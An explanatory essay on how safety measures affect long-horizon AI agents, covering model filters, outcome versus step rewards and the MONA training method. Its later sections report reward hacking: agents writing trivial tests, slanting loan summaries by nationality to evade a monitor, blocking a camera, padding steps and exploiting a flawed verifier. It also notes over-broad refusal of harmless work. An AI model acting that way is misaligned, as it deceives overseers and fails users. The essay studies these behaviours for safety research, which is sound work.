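The tasks were demanding enough to reveal a large compounding loss. Doubling the risk of failure at each step would have cut GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on airline tasks to about 5 per cent, which the results clearly rule out. They do not rule out a moderate loss. Each version made 150 attempts at these tasks, so if we treat the attempts as independent, the true loss in success rate could be as high as 9 percentage points. Under the constant-error formula, that would shorten the horizon by a quarter. The agents were also small, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no independent replication and rated the certainty of the finding "Very Low".

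Extra checking can lower task success. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that plan physical actions, found that asking models to reflect often reduced the share of tasks they completed.

### Filters on a leading model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a rare comparison of a leading model with and without certain filters. The two versions share the same weights, but Fable 5, the public version, has additional filters for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over when a filter was triggered. Mythos 5 lacks these filters, and only vetted partners can use it.

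| Benchmark | Without the filters (Mythos 5) | With the filters (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 95.5% | 95% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.3% | 80% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% |

The filters barely lowered scores on the first three benchmarks. The half-point drop on SWE-bench Verified is well within chance, but near the top of the scale even a drop that small matters. If it were real and applied to all of the agent's work, it would shorten the horizon by 10 to 12 per cent, depending on whether we use the constant-error formula or METR's curve.

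On Terminal-Bench, a filter interrupted 20.9 per cent of the trials, and Opus 4.8 finished them. The overall gap in success was 3.7 points, so if the filters didn't affect the other trials, success on the interrupted ones fell by about 18 points. The filters respond to particular topics, and a user whose work never touches those topics might lose nothing. Converting the overall gap into a change in horizon, which would be 25 to 30 per cent shorter, is therefore misleading.

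The result also depends on what happens after a stop. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API aren't switched to the older model automatically, so the request fails unless they have arranged a fallback. If every interrupted trial had failed, success on Terminal-Bench could not have exceeded 79 per cent.

A filter that wrongly flagged one request in a thousand would interrupt about 21 per cent of 235-request runs. It is unclear how many of the Terminal-Bench interruptions were mistakes, since some tasks may have involved the work that Anthropic meant to block. Anthropic acknowledges that it put wide coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

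The system card does not compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5 on its longest benchmarks. In FrontierSWE, an agent has 20 hours for each of 17 engineering problems, but Anthropic reports a result only for Fable 5. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild whole programs, and Anthropic reports only Mythos 5's result because the filters block that kind of work.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests in which Fable 5 passed 22.0 per cent of tasks overall and 17.6 per cent of those diverted to Opus 4.8. It argues that a score without the filters applies to a model the public can't use, while a score with them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts them. Measuring how much the filters lower the score requires both scores, taken at about the same time.

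Filters don't change the model's weights, so these figures don't measure how safety training affects reliability. The training most relevant to scheming is a method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, tried on o3 and o4-mini in 2025. They taught the models to reason about written rules against scheming before acting, and o3's rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. A test of covert actions doesn't measure whether a model has become less capable, however long the tasks are. The most obvious risks are extra steps and needless stops, because a model that reasons about rules before acting may use more tokens, and one that applies them too broadly may give up on harmless work.

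### Is the tax small, and does it shrink?

Even if all these results are right, safety measures may cause little trouble. The worst losses came from crude fine-tuning of fairly small models, and the filters on Anthropic's leading model barely lowered its scores on three of four benchmarks. Better training methods do less damage. Young cites one that protects a model's other abilities during safety training and loses less than 1 per cent on most benchmarks, and another that changes only a small part of the model and keeps losses within 1 per cent.

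Developers may also be able to restore some of the reliability lost in safety training without undoing that training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that tool-using agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84 per cent of their gain in safety, although their helpfulness rose only slightly.

Young offers a theoretical reason to expect the tax to shrink as models grow. A model represents what it is processing as a long list of d numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with d dimensions. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in this space. Safety training moves the point in the safety direction. If that direction is at right angles to the one for coding, coding is unaffected. Otherwise, the tax rate for coding is

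τ = cos²(α),

where α is the angle between the two directions. It is zero at 90 degrees and 0.25 at 60 degrees.

Some of the overlap between safety and other capabilities is inherent in the data, and increasing the model's size doesn't remove it. The rest arises because the model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, d. If m capabilities overlap with safety only for this second reason, together they add about m/d to the tax rate, so doubling d halves the amount they add. This benefit disappears if m also grows in proportion to d.

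The theory has not been tested, and Young does not present earlier findings as evidence for it. The tax rate measures how closely safety and a capability are linked, but not whether the capability suffers, which has to be calculated separately. The formula squares the cosine, so angles of 60 and 120 degrees give the same rate, even though moving in the safety direction improves the capability at 60 degrees and harms it at 120.

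Even if a safety measure adds fewer errors in larger models, it could shorten their horizons by a larger percentage. Suppose a model makes ten unrepaired errors per thousand steps and a safety measure adds one more, which shortens the horizon by 9 per cent. In a model four times as wide, the measure adds only a quarter as many errors, or one per 4,000 steps. If the larger model would otherwise make one error per thousand steps, the measure now shortens its horizon by 20 per cent. The percentage loss shrinks with scale only if the added errors fall by a larger proportion than the model's other errors.

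The method that lost less than 1 per cent on most benchmarks lost more on maths and coding. This matters here because many agents code for hours at a time.

Young proposes plotting the tax on each task against model size. If the tax falls as models grow, larger models will solve the problem. If it levels off, developers face a real trade-off. For agents, the plot should show the share of the horizon lost instead of benchmark points. Researchers would need pairs of models at three or more sizes, identical except for the safety measure, and tasks close to each model's own horizon. To tell which route caused any loss, they should also count needless stops and steps per task, and plant errors to measure recovery. A non-inferiority test at each size would keep them from concluding that the tax is small when the sample is too small to rule out a larger one.

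Leading developers already have some of the models needed for this test. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for chemical and biological risks partly with an earlier version that lacked harmlessness safeguards. It expected that version's relevant capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but did not compare the two directly. The two versions also came from different points in training, so a fair test would need a pair from the same point, one with the safeguards and one without.

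## Rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps

Most of the safety measures in the last section either teach a model what to refuse or check its actions as it works. A developer worried about scheming might instead change what it rewards the model for during training, so that the model never learns to pursue a distant result. This change could affect long tasks more than a filter does, because the reward determines which mistakes the model learns to avoid and which it learns to repair.

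In outcome-based reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a grader scores the finished work, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt each task several times. If run i scores oᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (oᵢ − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Every action in a run becomes more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If an agent searches the wrong files for 39 steps and finds a bug on the 40th, each of those 39 steps therefore gets as much credit as the discovery.

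In process-based supervision, the judge of each step may be a person, a model trained on people's judgments, or a general language model with written instructions. According to *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), outcome rewards became popular after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with simple rules for scoring answers. Outcome rewards are cheaper and easier to set up than step rewards.

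### Adding up the scores

Developers can use step scores in two ways. One is to add them up over the run. If step k scores rₖ and the run has K steps, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the total as

R = the sum of γᴷ⁻ᵏ × rₖ over all K steps,

where γ is at most 1 and a lower value gives early steps less weight. Training on this total credits an early step with the scores of later ones, so the model still learns to plan across the whole run. The other way is to optimise each step alone, so that the reward for step 12 depends only on the judge's verdict on step 12. MONA, the subject of the next section, is a method of this kind.

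Suppose that at step 12 an agent could write a misleading note that would raise the judge's scores for steps 13 to 40. Summed rewards encourage the agent to write it, while single-step rewards do so only if the judge scores the note itself highly. The same applies to useful preparation, such as a backup made at step 12 that would save the project at step 40. Summed rewards can teach the agent to make the backup even if the judge gives it no credit at the time. Single-step rewards can teach this only if the judge scores the backup highly before it proves useful.

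### The case for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit, made the best-known safety case for judging steps. They start from how people trust work they can't test beforehand. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched hundreds of similar telescopes succeed. A process-based AI system would likewise divide a job into parts that people understand, and its developers would judge each part by whether it was the right thing to do.

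Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer this. First, many important tasks provide no outcomes to train on. Nobody can wait thirty years to score a forecast, and AI alignment research has the same problem. Second, outcome measures have flaws that a capable enough system will exploit. If corrupting an institution or tampering with a sensor is the easiest way to get a high score, they expect optimisation to produce that behaviour eventually. Their alternative, like Carlsmith's billion-dollar example, trains the AI to propose actions that a supervisor approves of beforehand.

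This argument applies most clearly when each step is rewarded alone. If developers add up the judge's scores, the total becomes another outcome measure, and the model can learn to influence later scores.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a system end to end could almost always improve its results on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones and are now far better on standard tests. A commenter on their post doubts that companies would resist the pressure to train process-based systems end to end. Process-based systems also rely on dividing long jobs into short ones that make sense on their own, which is hardest for the kind of task in METR's suite.

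### Learning from one's own mistakes

Outcome training makes an agent work in situations its own mistakes have created. If the agent breaks a program at step 20, fixes it at step 30 and then succeeds, training reinforces the fix. It also reinforces the breakage, but over many attempts the runs without a breakage succeed more often, so the agent learns to avoid the error as well as to fix it. Outcome training can therefore raise the recovery rate without anyone labelling the errors. Outcome training may also be why the reasoning models tested by Sinha and colleagues resisted self-conditioning.

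The weakness of outcome rewards is that a single score gives little information about a long run. In GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of runs that all get the same score, a problem that *VeriGate* (2026) calls reward degeneracy. The table shows how quickly this becomes serious for an agent that has a constant error rate and attempts each task eight times.

| Task length | Success rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail |
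|---|---|---|
| The agent's 50% horizon | 50% | 0.4% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 10% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 60% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 97% |

Very short tasks are uninformative too. On tasks a quarter as long as the horizon, all eight attempts succeed 25% of the time. Outcome training therefore works best on tasks near the agent's current horizon, and developers have to lengthen the tasks as the agent improves.

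Even when some attempts succeed, the agent has to work out which of several hundred steps made the difference. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that outcome scores already contain some of this information when runs begin identically. If several runs share their first 20 steps and then diverge, their average score is in effect a score for those shared steps. But long agent runs usually diverge early. The two attempts at a bug fix that Bjarnason and colleagues compared diverged after 93 tokens.

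Having a judge score each of the 200 steps separately avoids this difficulty, but the agent then learns the judge's mistakes. It mainly learns the consistent ones, because random mistakes mostly cancel out over many attempts. Suppose that in two steps out of every thousand, the judge prefers an action that ruins the task to a sound one. A model that learns the judge's preferences perfectly will make the same two errors per thousand steps, which gives it a 50 per cent horizon of 346 steps if it can't repair them. Training with this judge would therefore increase the horizon fivefold for a model that used to make ten such errors per thousand steps, but halve it for a later model that would otherwise make only one.

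Outcome graders also make mistakes, and models can learn to exploit them just as thoroughly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment with a flawed automatic check. Before training, the check accepted 69.5 per cent of the model's answers and 30.5 per cent were correct. After GRPO training on only 320 responses, it accepted 99.4 per cent and 2.2 per cent were correct. The starting model already exploited the flaw often, so this was an easy case for cheating. On long tasks, though, an outcome grader judges the run only once, while a step judge can mislead the agent at every step.

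### What imitation learning predicts

The theory of how errors build up during training comes mainly from imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying an expert. Ross and Bagnell proved the basic result in 2010, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps, with each step costing at most 1, its total cost satisfies

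cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T²ε.

The chance of making a first mistake somewhere in T steps is roughly Tε. That mistake may take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where nothing it learned applies, and it may then go wrong on every remaining step, which can mean nearly T more mistakes. The bound on extra mistakes is therefore about T²ε. With an ε of 0.001, that is 10 in 100 steps and 40 in 200. The bound is tight, meaning that for some problems the number of mistakes does grow this fast.

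The remedy is to train the learner on the situations its own actions lead to. In DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues propose, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each situation that arose, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. After enough rounds, the learner makes about uTε extra mistakes over T steps, where u is the most extra mistakes one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is about three, an ε of 0.001 gives 0.3 extra mistakes in 100 steps and 0.6 in 200. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and extra mistakes can again grow with the square of T, so the method helps only when the expert could have recovered from the learner's mistakes.

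The squared bound is on the number of mistakes, and a ruined run that is twice as long can contain twice as many. It doesn't mean that an agent's success rate falls faster than the constant-error formula predicts. When only failing the task counts as a loss, the standard analysis gives an expected loss of at most about Tε, which is very close to the failure rate from the constant-error formula while Tε is small.

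Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can also do much better than the squared bound. They studied the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's actions. The total penalty over a demonstration depends on the probability of reproducing every action in it, so longer demonstrations are a stricter test, as long as one network makes all the decisions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network can represent the expert, the gap between its performance and the expert's grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the total reward is capped, as in a task that an agent either passes or fails, the number of demonstrations needed may not grow with T.

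Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. When they lengthened the episodes, the gap between learner and expert, as a share of the maximum reward, stayed the same or shrank slightly. For experts that act randomly, the square is still unavoidable in general.

Only part of this theory applies to judged steps. An agent in reinforcement learning acts for itself, so it meets the situations its own errors create, as in DAgger. The lesson about recoverable mistakes also carries over. But a judge scores what the agent did, whereas DAgger's expert supplies the right action. The closest match is AggreVaTe, which *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) describes as an extension of DAgger. It trains the learner to choose actions that would lead to the lowest loss on the task if the expert took over afterwards, so the learner need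 not copy the expert's exact choice. A judge that scored steps this way, and was accurate in the messy situations that agents create, should keep errors growing roughly in proportion to task length. A judge trained only on tidy, successful runs would have the same weakness as a learner trained only on the expert's path. Foster and colleagues' result is about copying demonstrations, so it gives no assurance about learning from scores.

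### Can outcomes teach as much as steps?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared process and outcome supervision for a learner given a fixed collection of n runs of H steps each. The learner sees the true reward for every step under process supervision, but only each run's total reward under outcome supervision.

Their method recovers the missing step rewards from the totals. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to each action in each situation, so that the rewards in every run add up as closely as possible to the observed total. This seems bound to fail, because a step scored too high and another scored too low could cancel out. But if many runs pass through the same situation, with different histories before it and different events after it, the errors can't cancel in all of them. The recovered rewards then predict the value of a new policy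 with an error of at most about

H^1.5 × √(C × log(N/δ) / n).

Here N is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new policy takes any particular action in a situation than the policy that produced the data does. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H.

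Those factors matter little in theory but a great deal for agents. To keep the error fixed, n has to grow with the cube of H. Going from 50 steps to 500 multiplies the number of runs the bound calls for by 1,000, and the total number of steps by 10,000, because each run is also ten times as long. The bound is an upper limit, and the paper leaves open whether a better proof could lower it.

Coverage is a further problem for language models. The result relies on different runs passing through the same situation. For most agents, the situation is the entire text so far, so runs that have diverged never reach the same situation again, and C becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole runs. If the new model is 1 per cent more likely to take each of 500 actions, the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. At 10 per cent, it is more than 10²⁰. The theorem is more reassuring for an agent whose situation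 can be summarised by something like the current state of its files.

Other theoretical results are less favourable to rewarding outcomes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that when the learner gathers its own data, some problems require exponentially more data with outcome feedback than with feedback on each step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, considers the narrower problem of learning to check a chain of n steps. It finds that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln(n), which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. All these results assume that the step labels are correct.

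Jia and colleagues also show that an action's advantage makes a good step score. The advantage is how much the action raises the chance of success compared with what a reference policy would usually do at that point. They prove that maximising the summed advantages of any reference policy leads to the same best behaviour as maximising the true reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead defines rₖ as the chance of success after the step. Adding up these chances can teach the wrong behaviour. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success could run ten pointless checks and collect another nine points, when finishing the job would earn it at most one. If the steps were scored by advantage, those checks would earn nothing.

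### Mathematics problems

In the first experiments, described in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained models on GSM8K, a set of short, school-level mathematics word problems. Models trained with outcome supervision got about as many final answers right as those trained with process supervision, and needed fewer labels. Getting the reasoning right as well required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. The best models cut the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

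*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a larger benefit on the harder problems of the MATH dataset. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the best. A reward model trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often than one trained on outcomes, and its lead widened as the number of solutions grew. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because the method seemed both safer and more capable.

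That claim doesn't extend easily to agents. The comparison involved choosing between finished solutions, so the model that wrote them wasn't trained on the step scores. It also required 800,000 human labels, as Chen and colleagues note. And an agent's wrong command may delete a file, whereas a wrong line in a solution can be corrected in the next line.

### Experiments on agents

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) ran one of the clearest comparisons on longer tasks, reported in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to edit film trailers with a command line and eight media tools. After outcome training, choosing shots, ordering them and making a rough cut each took 30 to 40 turns. The fourth task, Fine Cut, which adds sound and transitions, took more than 60.

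One version of the model learned from outcomes alone, through GRPO. In two others, another AI model judged every turn, and the advantage of turn t in run i became

Aᵢ,ₜ = outcome advantage of run i + λ × step advantage of turn t.

The step advantage compares a turn's score with scores at the same turn in other attempts. One version kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 training updates. The other reduced λ to zero between updates 20 and 30, then learned from outcomes alone. Scores run from 0 to 1. The average for the version with fixed λ is partly reconstructed from its overall score.

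| Training | Average score, three shorter types | Score on Fine Cut | Turns per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.15 | 42 | 1.5% |
| Outcomes only | 0.56 | 0.20 | 45 | 0.3% |
| Outcomes and steps, fixed weight | 0.41 | 0.24 | 82 | 44.1% |
| Outcomes and steps, weight reduced to zero | 0.57 | 0.29 | 57 | 6.2% |

When step rewards had a fixed weight, they removed most of the gain from outcome training on the shorter tasks. The judge gave higher scores when the agent inspected footage, reasoned at length and reconsidered its choices. This reward led the agent to do these things more and more, and the extra steps made it less reliable because it often ran out of turns before delivering anything. Late in training, the step scores kept rising while the outcome scores fell.

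On Fine Cut, both versions with step rewards beat outcome training, and the one with the declining weight scored 45 per cent higher. Zhao and colleagues suggest that outcome scores taught less here because the runs mixed good and bad turns, which an outcome score can't separate. In the untrained model's Fine Cut runs, the judge rated 17 per cent of turns good and 36 per cent bad, while in the other types it rated at most 12 per cent bad.

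The gain on Fine Cut is promising but uncertain, because it comes from 26 validation tasks based on six films and an AI model graded the results. Fine Cut also differs from the other tasks in more than length. The larger limitation for safety is that no version learned from step scores alone. The best version was trained only on outcomes for its last 20 updates, which a developer worried about long-term aims would want to avoid.

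Denser guidance can also fail completely. In another version, the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that could see turn-by-turn suggestions, and its overall score fell from 0.28 to 0.04. The earlier studies that Zhao and colleagues cite also disagree. In some, agents operating software interfaces did better with step-level signals than with outcomes alone. Another argues that outcome training is enough on long tasks if the agent explores widely.

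Models rewarded for each step often pad their work. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that produce many correct but irrelevant steps to collect more reward. In an example from *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on summed rewards learned to write only "thinking" steps and never solve the problem. The paper replaces the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, so that extra steps can't raise the reward. This suits tasks where a single error causes failure, since the worst step decides the result.

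Other remedies limit the judge's influence. *VeriGate* uses step scores only when outcome scores provide no signal, such as when every attempt fails. *ProCredit* (2026) replaces the judge with the task's acceptance tests, which it runs as the agent works, rewarding steps that lead to more of them passing. This gives denser feedback on tasks that have such tests, but it still rewards results, so it helps little with the safety case.

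### How well models judge long runs

Step rewards depend on the judge, and *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how good current judges are. It collected 1,000 agent runs on question answering, web research, tool use and customer service, and human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. After an error, every later step that relied on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected it. The correction counted as helpful, so a judge that followed this rule accurately would reward recovery.

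Twenty models then tried to reproduce the labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, matched 81.6 per cent of them and correctly identified the first error in 65.8 per cent of runs, including runs where it correctly found no error. People agreed with each other on 89.1 per cent of steps, so part of the shortfall comes from steps that are hard to classify. But the models were also biased towards labelling steps as helpful. When a model used as a judge misses an error, it rewards the error and may not reward the repair.

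Judges did worse on longer runs. In the longest quarter of runs in each dataset, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on the first error fell by 11 to 22 points. Fan and colleagues did not test judges on runs of hundreds of steps. Even among the failed customer-service runs, which were the longest on average, only 28 per cent had 16 steps or more.

Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents, but a relatively high share of its steps were labeled correct because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to make mistakes. Rewarding the average step score could therefore teach an agent to stop early, while rewarding the sum could teach it to add unnecessary steps.

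Step scores still add information when combined with outcomes. Fan and colleagues had models judge eight attempts at each GAIA question and choose the best. The models first predicted which attempts had succeeded, then used step scores to choose among those. All five judges did better this way than with the predictions alone, by 2 to 15 percentage points. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the smallest gains probably amount to one question.

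### When step rewards cost reliability

Step rewards are most likely to improve reliability when an agent fails nearly all its attempts, or when good and bad steps are so mixed that outcomes don't show which are which. Both situations are more common on tasks well beyond the agent's horizon. *RSPO* (2026) notes that dense step rewards speed up learning in such cases, even though they can conflict with the outcome. Step rewards do the least harm when they measure real progress and developers phase them out as the agent improves.

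Step rewards will probably reduce reliability once the agent makes fewer errors than it would learn from the judge, or when the judge rewards activity that uses up the agent's steps. A method that helps this year's model could therefore make its successor less reliable unless the judge improves too. The surveyed evidence doesn't give a simple rule about model size. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards.

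The risk is greatest when training rewards each step alone and never uses the outcome, which is also the version with the strongest safety case. Nothing in training then corrects a judge that consistently prefers a bad action, and the agent learns to prepare for later steps only as far ahead as the judge can predict. The agent experiments described here kept an outcome reward, so they don't measure how large the loss would be without one.

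A developer could estimate part of it before training. The developer would take situations from the agent's own runs, including some with planted errors, and ask the judge to choose between several possible next actions. Restarting the agent many times after each action would show which one most often leads to success. If the judge chooses an action clearly worse than the best one more often than the agent does, training on that judge will probably shorten the agent's horizon.

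## Training one step at a time with MONA

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method that rewards each step separately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed it in *MONA* to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by doing something the developers wouldn't want, and in the multi-step kind, no single step would earn the reward without the others. The judge, called the overseer, estimates how useful each step will be for the rest of the task. Training reinforces the step according to that estimate, whatever happens later.

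### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its action at step i makes the expected total of present and future rewards as large as possible:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … up to the last step.

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i, and γ, which is at most 1, gives distant rewards less weight. MONA replaces all the future rewards with a forecast:

rᵢ + fᵢ.

The term fᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the run turns out.

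Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass those tests. The overseer rates easy and thorough tests equally, but the agent's program passes 100 per cent of the easy ones and 80 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the test-writing step according to the program's later score, which pushes the agent towards easy tests. MONA rewards that step according to the overseer's rating alone, so the agent gains nothing by writing easy tests, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are easy.

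Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA training gives an agent no incentive, when it chooses a step, to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the forecast, for example by making a poor step look promising. It can also cheat within a single step. In some runs of the programming test, it wrote code that simply listed the expected answer to each test.

An agent might still carry out a long plan without being rewarded for it. In the post that introduced *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that every step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. An agent might also have picked up goals that differ from its reward.

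### Three tests

Both methods received the same rewards for each step in the experiments. They differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps, so any difference in the results comes from that and not from better supervision.

In Test-driven Development, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. The overseer, another copy of Gemini, scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. After about 500 training updates, the agent trained in the ordinary way had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.

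Loan Applications also had two steps. The agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the data Farquhar and colleagues built, nationality always predicted the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced nearly perfect scores, and the monitor rarely penalised the agent. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed at about the best possible without using nationality.

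Camera Dropbox is a toy world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent should deliver one box, but it can earn twice the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then delivering both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures from the original team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent used this trick in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

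| Test | What the system rewarded | What its designers wanted | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven Development | Correct tests, and code that passes them | Code that passes separate, thorough tests | Higher reward, worse code | Lower reward, better code |
| Loan Applications | Matching the recorded decisions | Decisions that ignore nationality | Nearly perfect score, using nationality | About 70% correct, without using nationality |
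| Camera Dropbox | Every box in the hole | Exactly one box in the hole | Usually blocks the camera and delivers both | Almost always delivers one box |

In all three tests, the agent trained with MONA earned less reward but did better by the designers' own standards. A developer who looked only at the rewards would conclude that MONA had made the agent worse. On the programming test, the designers' standards measured ability, so the alignment tax was negative.

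We can't tell from these results how much MONA reduces performance on ordinary work, because the researchers chose environments that were easy to hack. In Camera Dropbox, the forecasts also came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, so the overseer had no blind spots. When a commenter on the post asked for tests on tasks not selected this way, the team replied that it had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The core team had since moved on to other projects.

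### What the overseer doesn't foresee

On a long task, the main risk is an error that does no visible harm until much later. Suppose that at step 40 a coding agent chooses a file format that can't store some of the data it will need at step 300. Outcome training can teach the agent to avoid that choice without anyone working out what was wrong. Under MONA, the agent learns to avoid it only if the overseer recognises the problem at step 40.

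MONA has a similar weakness in training agents to recover from mistakes. An agent in trouble may do best to throw away an hour's work and start again. If the overseer thinks patching the existing work is more promising, training will reinforce patching, however often it fails. Farquhar and colleagues give the extreme case of a brilliant strategy that no overseer would have approved. Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, at first looked like a blunder to top players, so MONA would have had great difficulty producing it.

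An agent trained with MONA should still be able to recover from simple mistakes. Shah gives the example of an agent that is booking a restaurant table and clicks on the menu by mistake, which an inattentive overseer approves. The overseer can see the history of the run, so it should approve of going back and then clicking on the booking link. Shah expects an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, though he takes no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many careless approvals and would help with a wrong click, but not with the file format.

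In theory, MONA loses no performance if the overseer's forecasts are good enough. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer predicts exactly how well an ideal agent would do from that point on, MONA learns the best possible behaviour. If the overseer instead predicts how well a particular expert would do, MONA produces an agent at least as good as that expert. The second result uses much the same idea as AggreVaTe, the imitation method in the last section.

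However, small errors in the forecasts can add up. Forecasts within δ of the true chance of success can still be too high for a bad action and too low for a good one, so each choice can lower the agent's chance of success by up to 2δ. By a standard argument, its chance of success over T steps can be up to 2δT below the best possible. If forecasts are accurate to within 0.1 percentage points, the loss is at most 2 points on a 10-step task. On a 500-step task the bound is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Errors in real forecasts wouldn't lead to a bad choice at every step, but the guarantee weakens as tasks get longer.

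### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Before training, an agent makes ten unrepaired errors per thousand steps. Eight do harm at once, and two do harm only much later. Outcome training removes 90 per cent of both kinds, leaving one error per thousand steps. MONA removes 90 per cent of the errors the overseer recognises but none of the delayed errors it misses. If the overseer misses a share q of the delayed errors, 1 + 1.8q errors per thousand steps remain.

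| Share of delayed errors missed | Errors left per thousand steps | 50% horizon | Horizon lost compared with outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 693 steps | None |
| 10% | 1.18 | 587 steps | 15% |
| 25% | 1.45 | 478 steps | 31% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 364 steps | 47% |
| All | 2.80 | 247 steps | 64% |

Delayed errors made up only a fifth of the agent's errors before training, but if the overseer misses a quarter of them, the agent's horizon shrinks by nearly a third. A benchmark of ten-step tasks might show no loss, because each task would end before the delayed errors did any harm.

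The table's figures for outcome training are optimistic, because such training often has difficulty identifying which of several hundred steps caused a failure. If outcome training removed only half of the delayed errors, it would leave 1.8 errors per thousand steps and a horizon of 385 steps. MONA with an overseer who misses a quarter of those errors would give a longer horizon, 478 steps. MONA's effect on long tasks therefore depends on whether the overseer or the training run is better at tracing late failures to their causes. No experiment has yet compared the two on long tasks.

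### Widening the span

Developers can choose a compromise between MONA and ordinary training by optimising m steps together. In slightly simplified notation, the agent then maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + … + γᵐ⁻¹rᵢ₊ₘ₋₁ + fᵢ₊ₘ₋₁,

which is the rewards for m steps plus the overseer's forecast at the end of them. With m equal to 1, this is MONA. If m covers the whole task, it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

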